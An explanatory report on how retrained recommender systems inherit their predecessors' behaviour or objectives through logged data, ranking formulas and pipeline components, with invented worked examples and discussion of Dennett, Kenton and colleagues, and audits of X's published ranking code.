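# Inherited behaviour and inherited objectives in retrained recommender systems

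## How a recommender is retrained on its predecessor's logs

A recommender system is software that selects which items (videos, posts, products) to show a particular user. Platforms usually train it on records of how people responded to earlier recommendations, and retrain it as new records come in. The newer system, the successor, therefore learns from data that an older one, the predecessor, helped produce.

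When a platform retrains its recommender, perhaps under a new owner, the feed may look much as it did before. One possible reason is that the successor still has its predecessor's goal, such as raising the number of clicks. Another is that the goal has changed but has had little effect, because the training data consist largely of items the predecessor tended to show, and the successor learns to recommend them too. Better data would do little to fix the first problem, so anyone who wants to change the feed, or to judge a claim that someone has changed it, needs to know which explanation is right.

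"Goal" has a modest meaning here. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, set out the standard formulation, in which a utility function $f(u,i)$ assigns a number to each pair of user $u$ and item $i$, and the system recommends the item with the highest number:

$$i^*_u = \arg\max_i f(u,i)$$

Utility can mean the user's benefit or the provider's profit. Engineers can rarely observe either directly, so they give the system a measurable target, such as clicks or watch time, and estimate it from users' past choices.

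### One request, from candidates to log

Large platforms cannot run their best model on every item each time someone opens the app. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the usual solution as three stages: a fast search finds candidates, a more sophisticated model ranks them, and a re-ranking step accounts for business objectives such as diversity and monetization. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) reports that Pinterest's first stage cut billions of pins (images that users save to collections) to roughly 1,000 before any ranking.

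X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a reply by an author with a paid checkmark through the 2025 version, on its way to a viewer who does not follow that author. X first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. The reply comes through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts from elsewhere on the platform. A post that none of the sources picks up cannot appear in the ranked feed, however highly the later stages would have scored it.

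Filters then drop posts older than 48 hours, duplicates and anything the viewer has already seen. If the reply survives, a prediction model, meaning a component that estimates how likely a user is to act in some way, produces 15 probabilities for it: that this viewer will like it, answer it, repost it and so on. A ranking formula turns them into a single score,

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,i)$$

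where $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the estimated probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on item $i$, and $w_a$ is the value that the platform attaches to that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives some of the values for X's 2023 algorithm as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In the 2025 code the values all default to zero and X sets the real ones elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which actions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards.

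X then multiplies the post's score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. With these code defaults, the post keeps 0.5625 of its score. Further filters, if X has switched them on, remove posts that its language model Grok has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence. Finally, X mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules and shows them to the viewer.

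X has since rewritten the code, but the order of events is much the same. The documentation of X (2026) again lists candidate sources, filters, a model that predicts 15 actions, a weighted sum and more filters. Some of the weights are negative, so a likely block or report pushes a post down. The last item is a background step that stores information about the request for future use. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a feed with the same general shape. The pipeline is the whole arrangement, from candidate selection to the last filter. The prediction model is only one part of it, but when platforms speak of retraining, they often mean only that part.

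### What the logs contain

Logs record what the platform showed to whom, in which position, and what the user did. At Pinterest, Liu and colleagues logged the user, the user's recent activity, the pin the user was looking at and the list of recommended pins. Each recommended pin carried a label for the user's response: none, a closer look, a click, a long click or a save. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released logs from the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN. Each row holds features of the user and the item, the item's position on the page, whether the user clicked, and the probability with which the system displayed that item in that position. This probability is very useful, and it is missing from the Pinterest description.

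The logs record users' responses only to items the platform showed them. X may gather 1,700 candidates for a request, but the user can like or block only the posts that reach the screen. The rest should not be counted as rejections. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* that a missing click may mean either that the item did not interest the user or that the user never knew it existed.

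Engineers also thin the logs before training on them. For its older ranker, LinkedIn kept only about a tenth of the displays that got no clicks. Pinterest kept each pin that a user had engaged with and the two pins just above it, assuming the user had probably seen those.

### Logging policy, exposure, propensity and support

A hypothetical cooking app shows one video per visit. The table covers 1,000 visits by users whom the app treats exactly as it treats one user, Ana. All the numbers are invented.

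| Video | Chance of display | Times displayed | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.70 | 700 | 70 |
| Noodles | 0.25 | 250 | 25 |
| Knife skills | 0.05 | 50 | 10 |
| Fermentation | 0 | 0 | none possible |

The column of chances is the app's *logging policy* for Ana, meaning the probabilities with which the system that produced the logs chose what to show her. Saito and colleagues write a policy as $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability of showing item $a$ in situation $x$. An *exposure* is one instance of the app showing an item, so bread had 700 exposures. The *propensity* of a user-item pair is the probability that the logging policy showed that item to that user, which is 0.05 for Ana and knife skills. The *support* is the set of pairs with a propensity above zero. For Ana, it includes bread, noodles and knife skills, but not fermentation.

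Knife skills drew clicks on 20% of its displays, twice the rate for bread, yet bread supplies seven times as many clicks to the training data. With more traffic, the app could estimate the knife video's appeal well, since 100,000 visits would produce about 5,000 displays of it. Fermentation would still have zero displays. A low propensity makes evidence scarce, but a pair outside the support yields no direct evidence, however long the app runs.

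A system that always shows the top-scoring item has, for each request, a propensity of 1 for that item and 0 for all others. Some platforms therefore deliberately randomise some of their recommendations. For one week in 2019, ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each display to either a policy that picked items uniformly at random or one that favoured items with a good record. Both policies gave all 80 items in the largest campaign a non-zero chance of being shown, so they had the same support but different propensities. Pinterest set aside a small share of requests for random recommendations. Data from such randomised traffic do not reflect the ranking model's rankings.

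Papers define "propensity" differently. Chen and colleagues define it as the probability that a user's rating of an item appears in the data, which depends on both whether the system shows the item and whether the user chooses to rate it. In this report, it always means the probability that the system shows the item.

### The feedback loop

A recommender's logs are used to train the next model, which selects what people see, and their responses become the next logs. Chen and colleagues draw this as a circle from user to data to model and back to user. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) states more exactly that the pair $(A_t, R_t)$, the recommendations at step $t$ and the ratings that follow, depends on every earlier pair, from $(A_1, R_1)$ to $(A_{t-1}, R_{t-1})$. A recommender can therefore influence models beyond its immediate successor, because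 each new model learns from the logs of a predecessor that itself learned from the logs of the system before it.

Pinterest's engineers trained their first ranking model on logs from a period with no ranking model. After that, the logs mostly covered pins that the deployed model had ranked high. *DPR* (2023) states the general assumption that the old system affects which items users see, that this exposure affects the feedback data, and that the new model inherits the effect. This skew can make the new model copy the old one.

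The previous recommender only partly shapes the logs, though, because people also search, follow links from friends and have tastes of their own. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) accordingly lets its simulated users make some choices without the recommender. Engineers also choose what the new model predicts. If a log records clicks, saves and viewing time, they can train the model to predict any of these, and the feedback loop will occur whichever they pick.

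### Four events that go by the name of retraining

In a *routine refresh*, the platform trains the same kind of model for the same target on newer logs. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that platforms usually do this periodically to keep up with users' interests, and that engineers often leave the model's settings unchanged because tuning them takes a lot of resources. LinkedIn updates its feed models every day.

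*Training from scratch on old logs* discards the model weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts inside a prediction model. These are different from the $w_a$ of the ranking formula, which a platform can set by hand. LinkedIn trained its new ranker, Feed SR, this way. Hertel and colleagues call it a complete rewrite of the ranking stack, with a different architecture and about 80% fewer input features. But it was first trained on a year of displays from LinkedIn's own feed, most of which the older ranker had presumably ordered. The team also still judged it by the measures already in use, time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares.

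*Continued training from old weights* starts from the weights the previous training produced. Feed SR's daily updates work this way. The model receives a member's full history as input, but training corrects its errors only on newly observed interactions.

A *change of target* alters the system's purpose and need not involve new logs. Pinterest made such a change by changing the labels. It trained earlier versions of its ranker on an ordering of actions, with a save ranked above a long click, a long click above a click, and so on down to the pin only being displayed. It trained version 4 only on whether the user had saved the pin, because the team wanted to increase saves.

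X changed its ranking formula. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Suppose two posts have these invented probabilities: post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 10% of a like and 1% of a retweet, and post B has 1%, 30% and 2%. Under the old values, A ranks first with a score of 0.33 to B's 0.305. Lowering only the reply value puts B first, with 0.22 to A's 0.16, without any retraining.

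| Event | Logs | Model weights | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refresh | new | new or carried over | same |
| Training from scratch on old logs | old | new | same, unless changed separately |
| Continued training | usually new | carried over | same, unless changed separately |
| Change of target | old or new | old or new | new |
| Change of owner | may stay | may stay | may stay |

These events can coincide. LinkedIn's daily update is both a routine refresh and continued training, and a platform could adopt a new target on the same day it trains a fresh model on old logs.

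A change of owner transfers the right to make decisions about the pipeline, but the same model weights and ranking formula can keep serving the feed after the sale. The new owner may then order any of the four changes, or none. When an owner announces a retrained algorithm, as in the claims about TikTok's US service, the public cannot tell from the word "retrained" alone whose logs were used in training, whether the old weights were also used, or what the new system is meant to optimize.

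## What inheriting behaviour and inheriting an objective mean

Suppose the owners of the hypothetical cooking app retrain its recommender. Engineers built the predecessor to raise clicks, but it showed Ana the bread video on 70% of her visits, although users like her click on the knife-skills video twice as often. A successor that also shows her mostly bread has kept the predecessor's habit. A successor that switches to knife skills looks quite different, but gets more of the clicks the engineers were after in the first place. (All figures for the app, here and below, are invented.)

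### Two testable hypotheses

*Inherited behaviour* is resemblance to the predecessor that disappears when engineers remove the skew from the training data without changing the successor's target. *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (2020) also describes this skew. It left the app with 70 clicks on bread, 25 on noodles and 10 on knife skills, so a successor that simply counts clicks puts bread first. Dividing each count by the video's chance of display (0.70, 0.25 and 0.05) gives 100, 100 and 200, which puts knife skills first even though the target is still clicks.

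One way to measure the resemblance is to ask how much the two systems' mixes of recommendations overlap:

$$A(\pi,\pi_0)=\sum_a \min\big(\pi(a),\,\pi_0(a)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the predecessor's chance of showing item $a$ and $\pi(a)$ is the successor's. The overlap is 1 for identical mixes and 0 for mixes with nothing in common. If the successor always shows its top video, it shows bread when trained on the raw counts, with an overlap of 0.70, and knife skills when trained on the rebalanced counts, with an overlap of 0.05. The difference, 0.65, is inherited behaviour. Any overlap that remains after rebalancing needs another explanation. A video may simply suit the user, or the same filters may have removed everything else.

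*Inherited objective* means that the successor still pursues the old target, the quantity that engineers built the predecessor to raise, even where this requires departing from the predecessor's choices. Testing for it requires discriminating cases, which are requests where copying the predecessor and pursuing the old target lead to different recommendations. Ana's visit is one such case. If the predecessor had already been showing her the video she was most likely to click, a copy and a click-maximiser would both recommend it, and we could not use her visit to distinguish them.

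The hypotheses also predict different responses to repairs. Rebalancing the logs should weaken inherited behaviour, but it would just help a system that pursues clicks find more of them. Changing the target should redirect a system that pursues clicks, but the successor may keep showing too much bread if the logs stay skewed. An experiment therefore has to vary the data and the target separately.

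### Copying and pursuing can go together

A successor can inherit its predecessor's behaviour, its objective, both or neither. For each case, the table shows a version of the cooking app, its overlap with the predecessor and the clicks it would get from 1,000 visits.

| | Pursues clicks | Does not pursue clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Seeks clicks, but with a penalty for straying from the predecessor. Shows 52.5% knife skills, 35% bread, 12.5% noodles. Overlap 0.525, 152.5 clicks | Only reproduces the predecessor's displays. Shows 70% bread, 25% noodles, 5% knife skills. Overlap 1, 105 clicks |
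| Does not copy | Seeks clicks, using rebalanced logs. Always shows knife skills. Overlap 0.05, 200 clicks | Seeks full viewings, using data from random displays. Always shows noodles, which users most often watch to the end. Overlap 0.25, 100 clicks |

Resemblance is a misleading sign of an inherited objective here. The pure imitator has the largest overlap of the four systems, but it would keep showing bread even if people stopped clicking on it. The system that pursues clicks most effectively has the smallest overlap.

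The penalty in the top-left cell is a real technique. *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation* (2023) trains a recommender on a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{reward}}(\theta) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term falls as the expected reward rises. The second averages over the choices in the logs and grows when the new policy $\pi_\theta$ gives a low probability to an action $a$ that the old system took in situation $s$. The new system is trained only to maximise reward when $\beta$ is zero, and it learns to imitate the old system when $\beta$ is very large. If the reward is the cooking app's click rate, a $\beta$ of 0.0525 produces exactly the mix in the table.

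Engineers have good reason to add such a penalty, because a model that strays far from the logged choices has to extrapolate from little evidence. In the paper's experiments, a constraint of this kind was critical to good performance. Copying the logged choices can therefore be a way to pursue the old target.

Other methods reduce copying but keep the target. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a model for the candidate-selection stage on logs from an older policy. It weights each logged choice by the new policy's probability of making it, divided by the old policy's. If the old policy showed the knife skills video 5% of the time and its successor always shows it, each logged display of that video would get a weight of 1/0.05, or 20.

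*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the results of one such correction. In a simulation where the logging policy showed the least rewarding items too often, an uncorrected learner copied the skew and missed the best item, while a corrected one found it. On a live video service, the correction nearly tripled nominations of videos from outside the historical top ranks. This is good evidence that the system copied less, but weaker evidence that it served its target better. The survey links a 0.85% gain in watch time to a further correction for recommending several videos at once.

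### A new target that favours the same items

There is a third possible explanation for a familiar-looking feed. The owners may really have replaced the old target, but the new one happens to favour many of the same items. Suppose the cooking app now aims for full viewings instead of clicks, and consider three users:

| User | Predecessor's usual choice | Highest chance of a click | Highest chance of a full viewing |
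|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bread | knife skills | noodles |
| Ben | bread | knife skills | knife skills |
| Cara | bread | bread | bread |

Cara's visits don't help distinguish the explanations, because all three predict that the successor will show her bread. If the successor shows Ben knife skills, it is not simply copying the predecessor, but it could be pursuing either the old target or the new one. Only Ana's visits distinguish all three explanations. To show that a successor has inherited its objective, we therefore need requests for which the old target leads to a different recommendation from both the new target and the predecessor's habits.

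This kind of coincidence is likely when one target is a means to the other. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) reports that, in experiments, people with feeds ranked by engagement keep using a platform substantially more than people with chronological feeds. A platform that switched its target from engagement to retention (whether users keep coming back) might therefore keep much of its old feed because that feed also serves the new target. But the essay notes that the posts with the highest predicted engagement are often clickbait, spam or scams, and that low-quality content typically hurts retention. Those posts are a good place to look for a difference between the two targets.

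In other settings, the targets are easier to tell apart. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) compares ranking models for online shopping that differ only in whether they were trained to predict clicks, additions to the basket or orders. This choice significantly changed the value of goods sold. Clicks and orders were too weakly correlated for clicks to replace orders as the target when a shop wants revenue. If a shop switched its target from clicks to orders and its recommendations barely changed, similarity between the targets would be a less convincing explanation than it would be for engagement and retention.

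### Four things called the objective

So far, "target" has meant the quantity engineers built a system to increase. "Objective" is less precise because people use it to mean at least four things.

The first is the *loss*, the number that training reduces by adjusting a model's weights. *Correct and Weight* (2026) uses "learning objectives" in this sense. A common loss, which *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (2026) uses in its main derivation, is binary cross-entropy:

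$$\ell = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of a click, and $y$ is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. If users click on bread 10% of the times it is shown, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.10. A model can therefore achieve a very low loss by predicting accurately, even if users click on almost nothing.

People also call the *ranking formula* the objective, because it determines which predictions the system rewards and by how much. Others mean the *outcome* the system tends to bring about. Still others mean the *intention* of its owners or designers, which can be broad. For example, *Talos* (2026) describes the primary objective of recommender systems as predicting the items that best match a user's preferences.

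All four differed from one another in the feed that Facebook introduced in 2018 to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* reconstructs how the feed worked from the company's descriptions and leaked documents.

| Sense of "objective" | Facebook's feed |
|---|---|
| Loss | Accurate predictions of likes, comments and other interactions |
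| Ranking formula | A weighted sum of those predictions, adjusted for how close the user is to the poster |
| Outcome | Wider reach for posts that provoked outrage and division |
| Intention | Less content from media and brands, more from friends and family |

The essay interprets the adjustment for closeness as a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family, even if that reduced short-term engagement somewhat. If engagement were all that mattered, the model could have learned from the data how much each user engages with friends, without a separate adjustment. According to the essay, the change had the opposite of the intended effect.

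Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. They found that the engagement-based ranking also amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, an outcome few people would write into a formula. They then explored ranking by users' stated preferences, which reduced angry and partisan content but may have strengthened echo chambers.

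An inherited objective, as defined above, concerns what the predecessor's labels and ranking formula rewarded. If Facebook had retrained its feed for a different target and outrage had kept spreading, that alone would not have shown that the old target survived, because outrage had never been the target. An owner who announces that an algorithm has a new objective may only mean that the company has new plans for it, which do not by themselves change the formula.

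### When a recommender has a goal

Some readers will object that software has no goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers a similar objection about AI agents by using words like "goal" in a purely behaviourist sense, in which an agent behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs and need not feel anything when it fails. Even in this sense, people disagree about what counts as having a goal.

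#### Dennett: does the goal help us predict?

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire, and predict that it will act accordingly.

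Describing a system as having beliefs and desires is useful when it helps us predict something we didn't already know. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that. Similarly, saying that the pure imitator "wants Ana to see bread" only restates the logs. But if the app adds a dumpling video that draws clicks on 30% of its displays, the description "the app pursues clicks" lets us predict that dumplings will soon replace knife skills. On Dennett's view, successful predictions of this kind are evidence that a successor has inherited its objective.

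Later authors disagree about how much this establishes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, and warns that talk of intentions can come from the observer's habits of interpretation. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. Dennett's text is closer to the second reading. He writes that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

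However, he treats simple devices as borderline cases. A thermostat connected to different equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little in the thermostat itself makes its goal about heat. Similarly, the same recommender code would optimise for purchases if its labels were purchases. To tell whether a successor has inherited a goal, one should therefore check both its model weights and what its training and formula connect it to.

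#### Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt?

A system can produce the right result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not change. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose calling a system an agent if it would choose differently when its choices had different effects. A mouse that usually goes right because the cheese is usually on the right meets this condition if it starts going left once it has had the chance to learn that the cheese has moved.

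We can apply the same test to the cooking app. Suppose its designers give the bread video a new thumbnail, which raises its click rate from 10% to 30% but leaves the number of full viewings unchanged. They then retrain all the versions of the app. The click-seeking version without a penalty switches from knife skills to bread. The version that seeks full viewings stays with noodles, and the pure imitator keeps its old mix. The click-seeking version's recommendations are now more like the predecessor's, but it switched because of the change in clicks. On this criterion, such changes in what a version recommends are the evidence that matters.

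Retraining the app matters because, as Kenton and colleagues note, a trained policy generally does not count as an agent on their definition, since it is frozen and will not adapt. The training process does count. Until its next update, even the click-seeking app would go on showing knife skills, however much the new thumbnail increased clicks on bread. The goal therefore belongs to the model together with the process that retrains it. An imitator's training process also has a goal in this sense, but that goal is to match the predecessor.

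The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose the app really pursues revenue, and clicks matter only because they bring in advertising money. An investigator who records clicks but not revenue will mistake clicks for the goal. One remedy, based on Kenton and colleagues' method, is to cut the link between clicks and revenue. A system that pursues revenue will then stop responding to changes in clicks alone. Platforms can run this test, but outsiders can rarely change a recommender's environment and wait for it to be retrained.

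#### The recommender as a tool

One could also hold that a recommender is just a tool and that only its operators have goals. Edelson's *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them* fits this view when it says that companies' business models drive the design of their feeds, much as people build different vehicles for different purposes. The relevant evidence would then be the operators' business model, their internal documents and the measures they use to decide whether to launch a new version. LinkedIn rewrote its ranker but still judged it by time spent and the volume of interactions, which on this view would be strong evidence of continuity.

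This view keeps attention on the people responsible for the system. But it helps little in predicting how a feed will behave when the system's effects differ from its operators' intentions, as they did at Facebook.

#### Can behaviour settle the question?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because we can always describe a goal more specifically. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Likewise, a recommender might be raising clicks in general, clicks within the current session or clicks from frequent users, and its choices may fit all three descriptions.

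They also warn against confusing lacking a goal with being unable to reach it. A successor might pursue clicks but still show Ana bread because its model is too weak to detect that knife skills would appeal to her. They discuss a proposal to estimate what a system is capable of, then compare its behaviour with the best it could do.

These problems are serious for a single score of how goal-directed a system is, but less so for the question of inheritance, which compares specified targets, such as clicks and full viewings, on requests where they recommend different things. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a measure can indicate how well a formal model fits a system, and this comparison needs little more than that. However, it cannot detect a target that nobody included. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a related warning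 that as systems become more capable, their good behaviour becomes weaker evidence that their goals are good.

The choice between these views can matter when a platform is sold. Suppose a company buys the cooking app because it wants more full viewings, but keeps the click-based formula and the regular retraining. By Dennett's standard, the app still pursues clicks, because that description predicts what it will recommend next. By Kenton and colleagues' standard it does too, because each round of retraining still follows the clicks. But if only operators have goals, the app's purpose changed on the day of the sale, and the new owner has bought a system that serves the new purpose poorly.

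## Objectives in the ranking formula and in the prediction models

If the company that bought the cooking app had kept the model and replaced the click-based formula, the app could have stopped optimizing for clicks the same day. Whether an old target survives therefore depends on whether the new owner changed the part of the pipeline that contained it.

### How the formula can reverse a feed

Most of the feeds described so far sort items by a sum of predicted probabilities $p_k$, each multiplied by the platform's weight $w_k$ for that action:

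$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Take two posts, a joke and a question, with invented probabilities:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 1 | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Question | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The prediction model supplies the same four probabilities whatever the weights are. The joke ranks first if replies and likes have equal weight, but the question ranks first if a reply counts 20 times as much as a like. If a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight $w$, the joke scores $0.10 + 0.01w$ and the question scores $0.04 + 0.03w$, so the question ranks first once $w$ exceeds 3.

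Examples like this one support the argument that an accurate predictor has no preference for clicks, so the objective must lie in the formula and the sort. The cross-entropy loss described earlier rewards accuracy, not clicks. A perfectly calibrated model even has a higher average loss when users click on 30% of displays (about 0.61) than when they click on 10% (about 0.33), because the outcome is harder to predict. (A predictor whose forecasts affect its own future data raises a further problem, which the next section takes up.)

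X's model predicts blocks as well as likes, but few people would conclude that its objective is to get authors blocked. A platform that wanted quieter comment sections could use the same prediction model as in the example and give replies a weight of −1 in the ranking formula. The joke would then score 0.09 and the question 0.01.

If this argument is right, an owner who retrains only the prediction model updates some estimates but doesn't change the objective. I think the argument is mostly right for this design, but it needs several qualifications.

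### Weights mean little without the predictions

The argument depends on the predictions being accurate. Suppose a faulty retraining makes the model predict a tenth of the true chance of a reply, 0.001 for the joke and 0.003 for the question. With weights of 1 and 20, the joke now scores 0.12 and the question 0.10. The formula is unchanged, but the feed is ordered as if someone had cut the weight on replies from 20 to 2.

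A platform can also change a weight without changing how much replies count in the ranking. X cut its reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0, but it had also replaced its prediction model. If the new model gave reply probabilities 2.7 times as high for the same posts, the lower weight would exactly cancel the difference. There is no evidence that this happened, but we cannot tell from the two published weights alone whether X decided to value replies less.

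Weights for rare actions are also easy to misread. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. According to JOPR, a comment in the code explains that the weights multiply a viewer's predicted probability of acting, not the number of likes and reports a post has already received, and that they partly compensate for how rare some actions are. People were therefore wrong to infer that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 1 in 50 chance of liking a post and a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it (invented figures), the predicted like adds 0.01 to the score and the predicted report subtracts 0.00234.

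That walk-through relies on an AI-assisted reading of the code, so its details deserve some caution, but other sources support two of its main figures. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* gives 5.0 for a reply, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like.

A platform may also choose its weights by optimisation. Engineers could try many sets of weights, keep the set that produces the most time spent, and repeat the search whenever they replace the prediction model. The tuning procedure would then still use the old target, and the weights might have to change to keep maximising time spent.

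### Choosing what to predict

A formula can reward only what some model predicts. If the cooking app has a model for clicks and none for full viewings, its new owner cannot make the feed favour full viewings just by editing the formula. Engineers would first have to record viewings, label the data and train another model. The person who chose the prediction targets therefore limited the objectives the formula could have, without choosing among them.

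X's treatment of viewing time shows the difference. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* found that the 2023 formula apparently didn't use predictions about implicit actions, such as pausing over a tweet. The essay argues that this was good, because optimising for such actions promotes trashy content that people stare at but would never share. By 2026, X's model predicted whether a viewer would linger on a post. JOPR reports that in the August code this yes-or-no prediction has a weight of zero, while each predicted second of viewing has a weight of 0.004. At that weight, 125 predicted seconds add as much to a score as a like predicted with certainty.

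So a platform can predict an outcome for years without optimizing for it, then start optimizing for it by changing just one number in a configuration file.

### What happens before and after the formula

A third post in the example, a correction to a false story, might have a 0.01 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of a reply. With weights of 1 and 20, it would score 1.21, higher than both of the others. But if engineers built the candidate selection stage years ago to find posts that people like, that stage might discard the correction, and the formula would then rank the question first with 0.64. The owner has changed the formula, but the old target still determines which posts the formula can rank.

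Twitter's 2023 code contained a conflict of this kind. 21CTO's *Inside Twitter’s Open‑Source Recommendation Algorithm* quotes a file from the component that gathers candidate posts. The file gave retweets a weight of 20 and replies a weight of 1, while the main ranking formula gave retweets a weight of 1 and replies 13.5. The numbers are not on the same scale, since the names in the file suggest that it weighs counts of past actions, but the two stages put replies and retweets in opposite orders. In *Twitter Algorithm Review*, the blogger pashanomics suspected a similar mismatch between Twitter's quick first ranker and its main one, and compared the stages to gates with different criteria. Such mismatches probably explain some of the contradictory lists of "what the algorithm rewards" that circulated at the time.

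The 2026 system also selects posts before scoring them with the weighted sum. To find posts from accounts a viewer does not follow, X represents the viewer and each post as a list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose lists most closely match the viewer's. Editing the weights therefore does not directly change which posts this search retrieves.

The system applies more rules after it sums the weighted predictions. In JOPR's account of the August code, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Another rule can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. These rules serve variety and help newcomers, but neither aim is among the predicted actions, so someone who read only the list of weights would miss both.

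A platform can also build an aim into the formula as an exception to the usual weights. X raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. If the chance of a reply is 2%, the reply term rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The higher weight mainly helps those posts that the viewer is likely to reply to.

### Swapping one component at a time

When a target is spread over several parts, engineers can measure how much each part contributes. They replace one part, hold the others fixed, rerun everything downstream and measure the change in the old target.

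Suppose a video app's new owner wants full viewings instead of clicks and has replaced both the candidate selection stage and the formula. The table gives invented numbers of clicks per 1,000 visits for each combination of old and new parts:

| | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Old candidate selection | 200 | 190 |
| New candidate selection | 195 | 120 |

Replacing only the formula reduces the number of clicks by 10, and replacing only candidate selection reduces it by 5, but replacing both reduces it by 80. Either old part can keep the system favouring clicks almost on its own. The old candidate selection supplies mostly videos that attract clicks, so the new formula has little else to choose from. When only candidate selection is replaced, the old formula still picks out the few videos that attract clicks from the wider range it receives. An engineer who tested only the separate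 replacements might therefore wrongly conclude that neither part had much effect on clicks.

One can divide the 80 clicks between the parts by averaging each part's effect over both orders of replacement. The formula accounts for 10 clicks if replaced first and 75 if replaced second, an average of 42.5. Candidate selection accounts for 5 if replaced first and 70 if replaced second, an average of 37.5. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result.

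#### FunnelAudit

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how often single swaps miss a component's influence. The researchers built recommenders from public data on films, beauty products and online retail. In each, nine retrieval routes propose up to 200 items apiece, a rule merges the proposals, and a ranker displays the top ten. The researchers took 258,809 pairs of a user and an item the user later chose, and asked which components put the item in the top ten or kept it out.

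Under their definition, a part is responsible if switching it off changes the outcome, either immediately or after some other parts have been switched off without changing the outcome themselves. If the smallest such set of other parts has $\kappa$ members, the degree of responsibility is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\kappa}$$

so a part that makes the difference alone scores 1, and one that needs three others switched off first scores 1/4.

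One of their cases concerns a user whose top ten did not include *Mary Poppins*. Seven routes had proposed the film, but the ranker put it 15th. Switching off an eighth route, which had never proposed it, made no difference. Switching off three of the other routes instead also left the film out of the top ten. When the researchers switched off all four, it rose to sixth place. The eighth route had been supporting rival films, which took up the limited places on the list passed to the ranker.

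Between 4.24% and 16.24% of the cases had at least one responsible part, depending on the data and the merging rule. Of the responsible parts, 92.55% to 99.64% made a difference only after other parts had been switched off, so testing parts one at a time missed them. The interaction in the video app's table may therefore be fairly common, at least where several routes can supply the same item.

Changing the merging rule altered whether an item made the top ten in at most 2.39% of cases. But for items that stayed out under both rules, the sets of responsible routes differed by 21.44% to 54.05%, where 0% means identical sets and 100% means no overlap. Two pipelines can therefore produce nearly the same recommendations even when different parts determine them.

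Li and colleagues also checked whether Shapley values could identify the responsible part instead. For the absent items that had a responsible part, the part with the highest Shapley value was responsible in only 25.26% to 60.52% of cases. They conclude that Shapley values cannot establish which part was responsible in an individual case, not that they measure average credit badly. An old target such as total clicks is a sum over many requests, so an average is more appropriate for it than it was for *Mary Poppins*.

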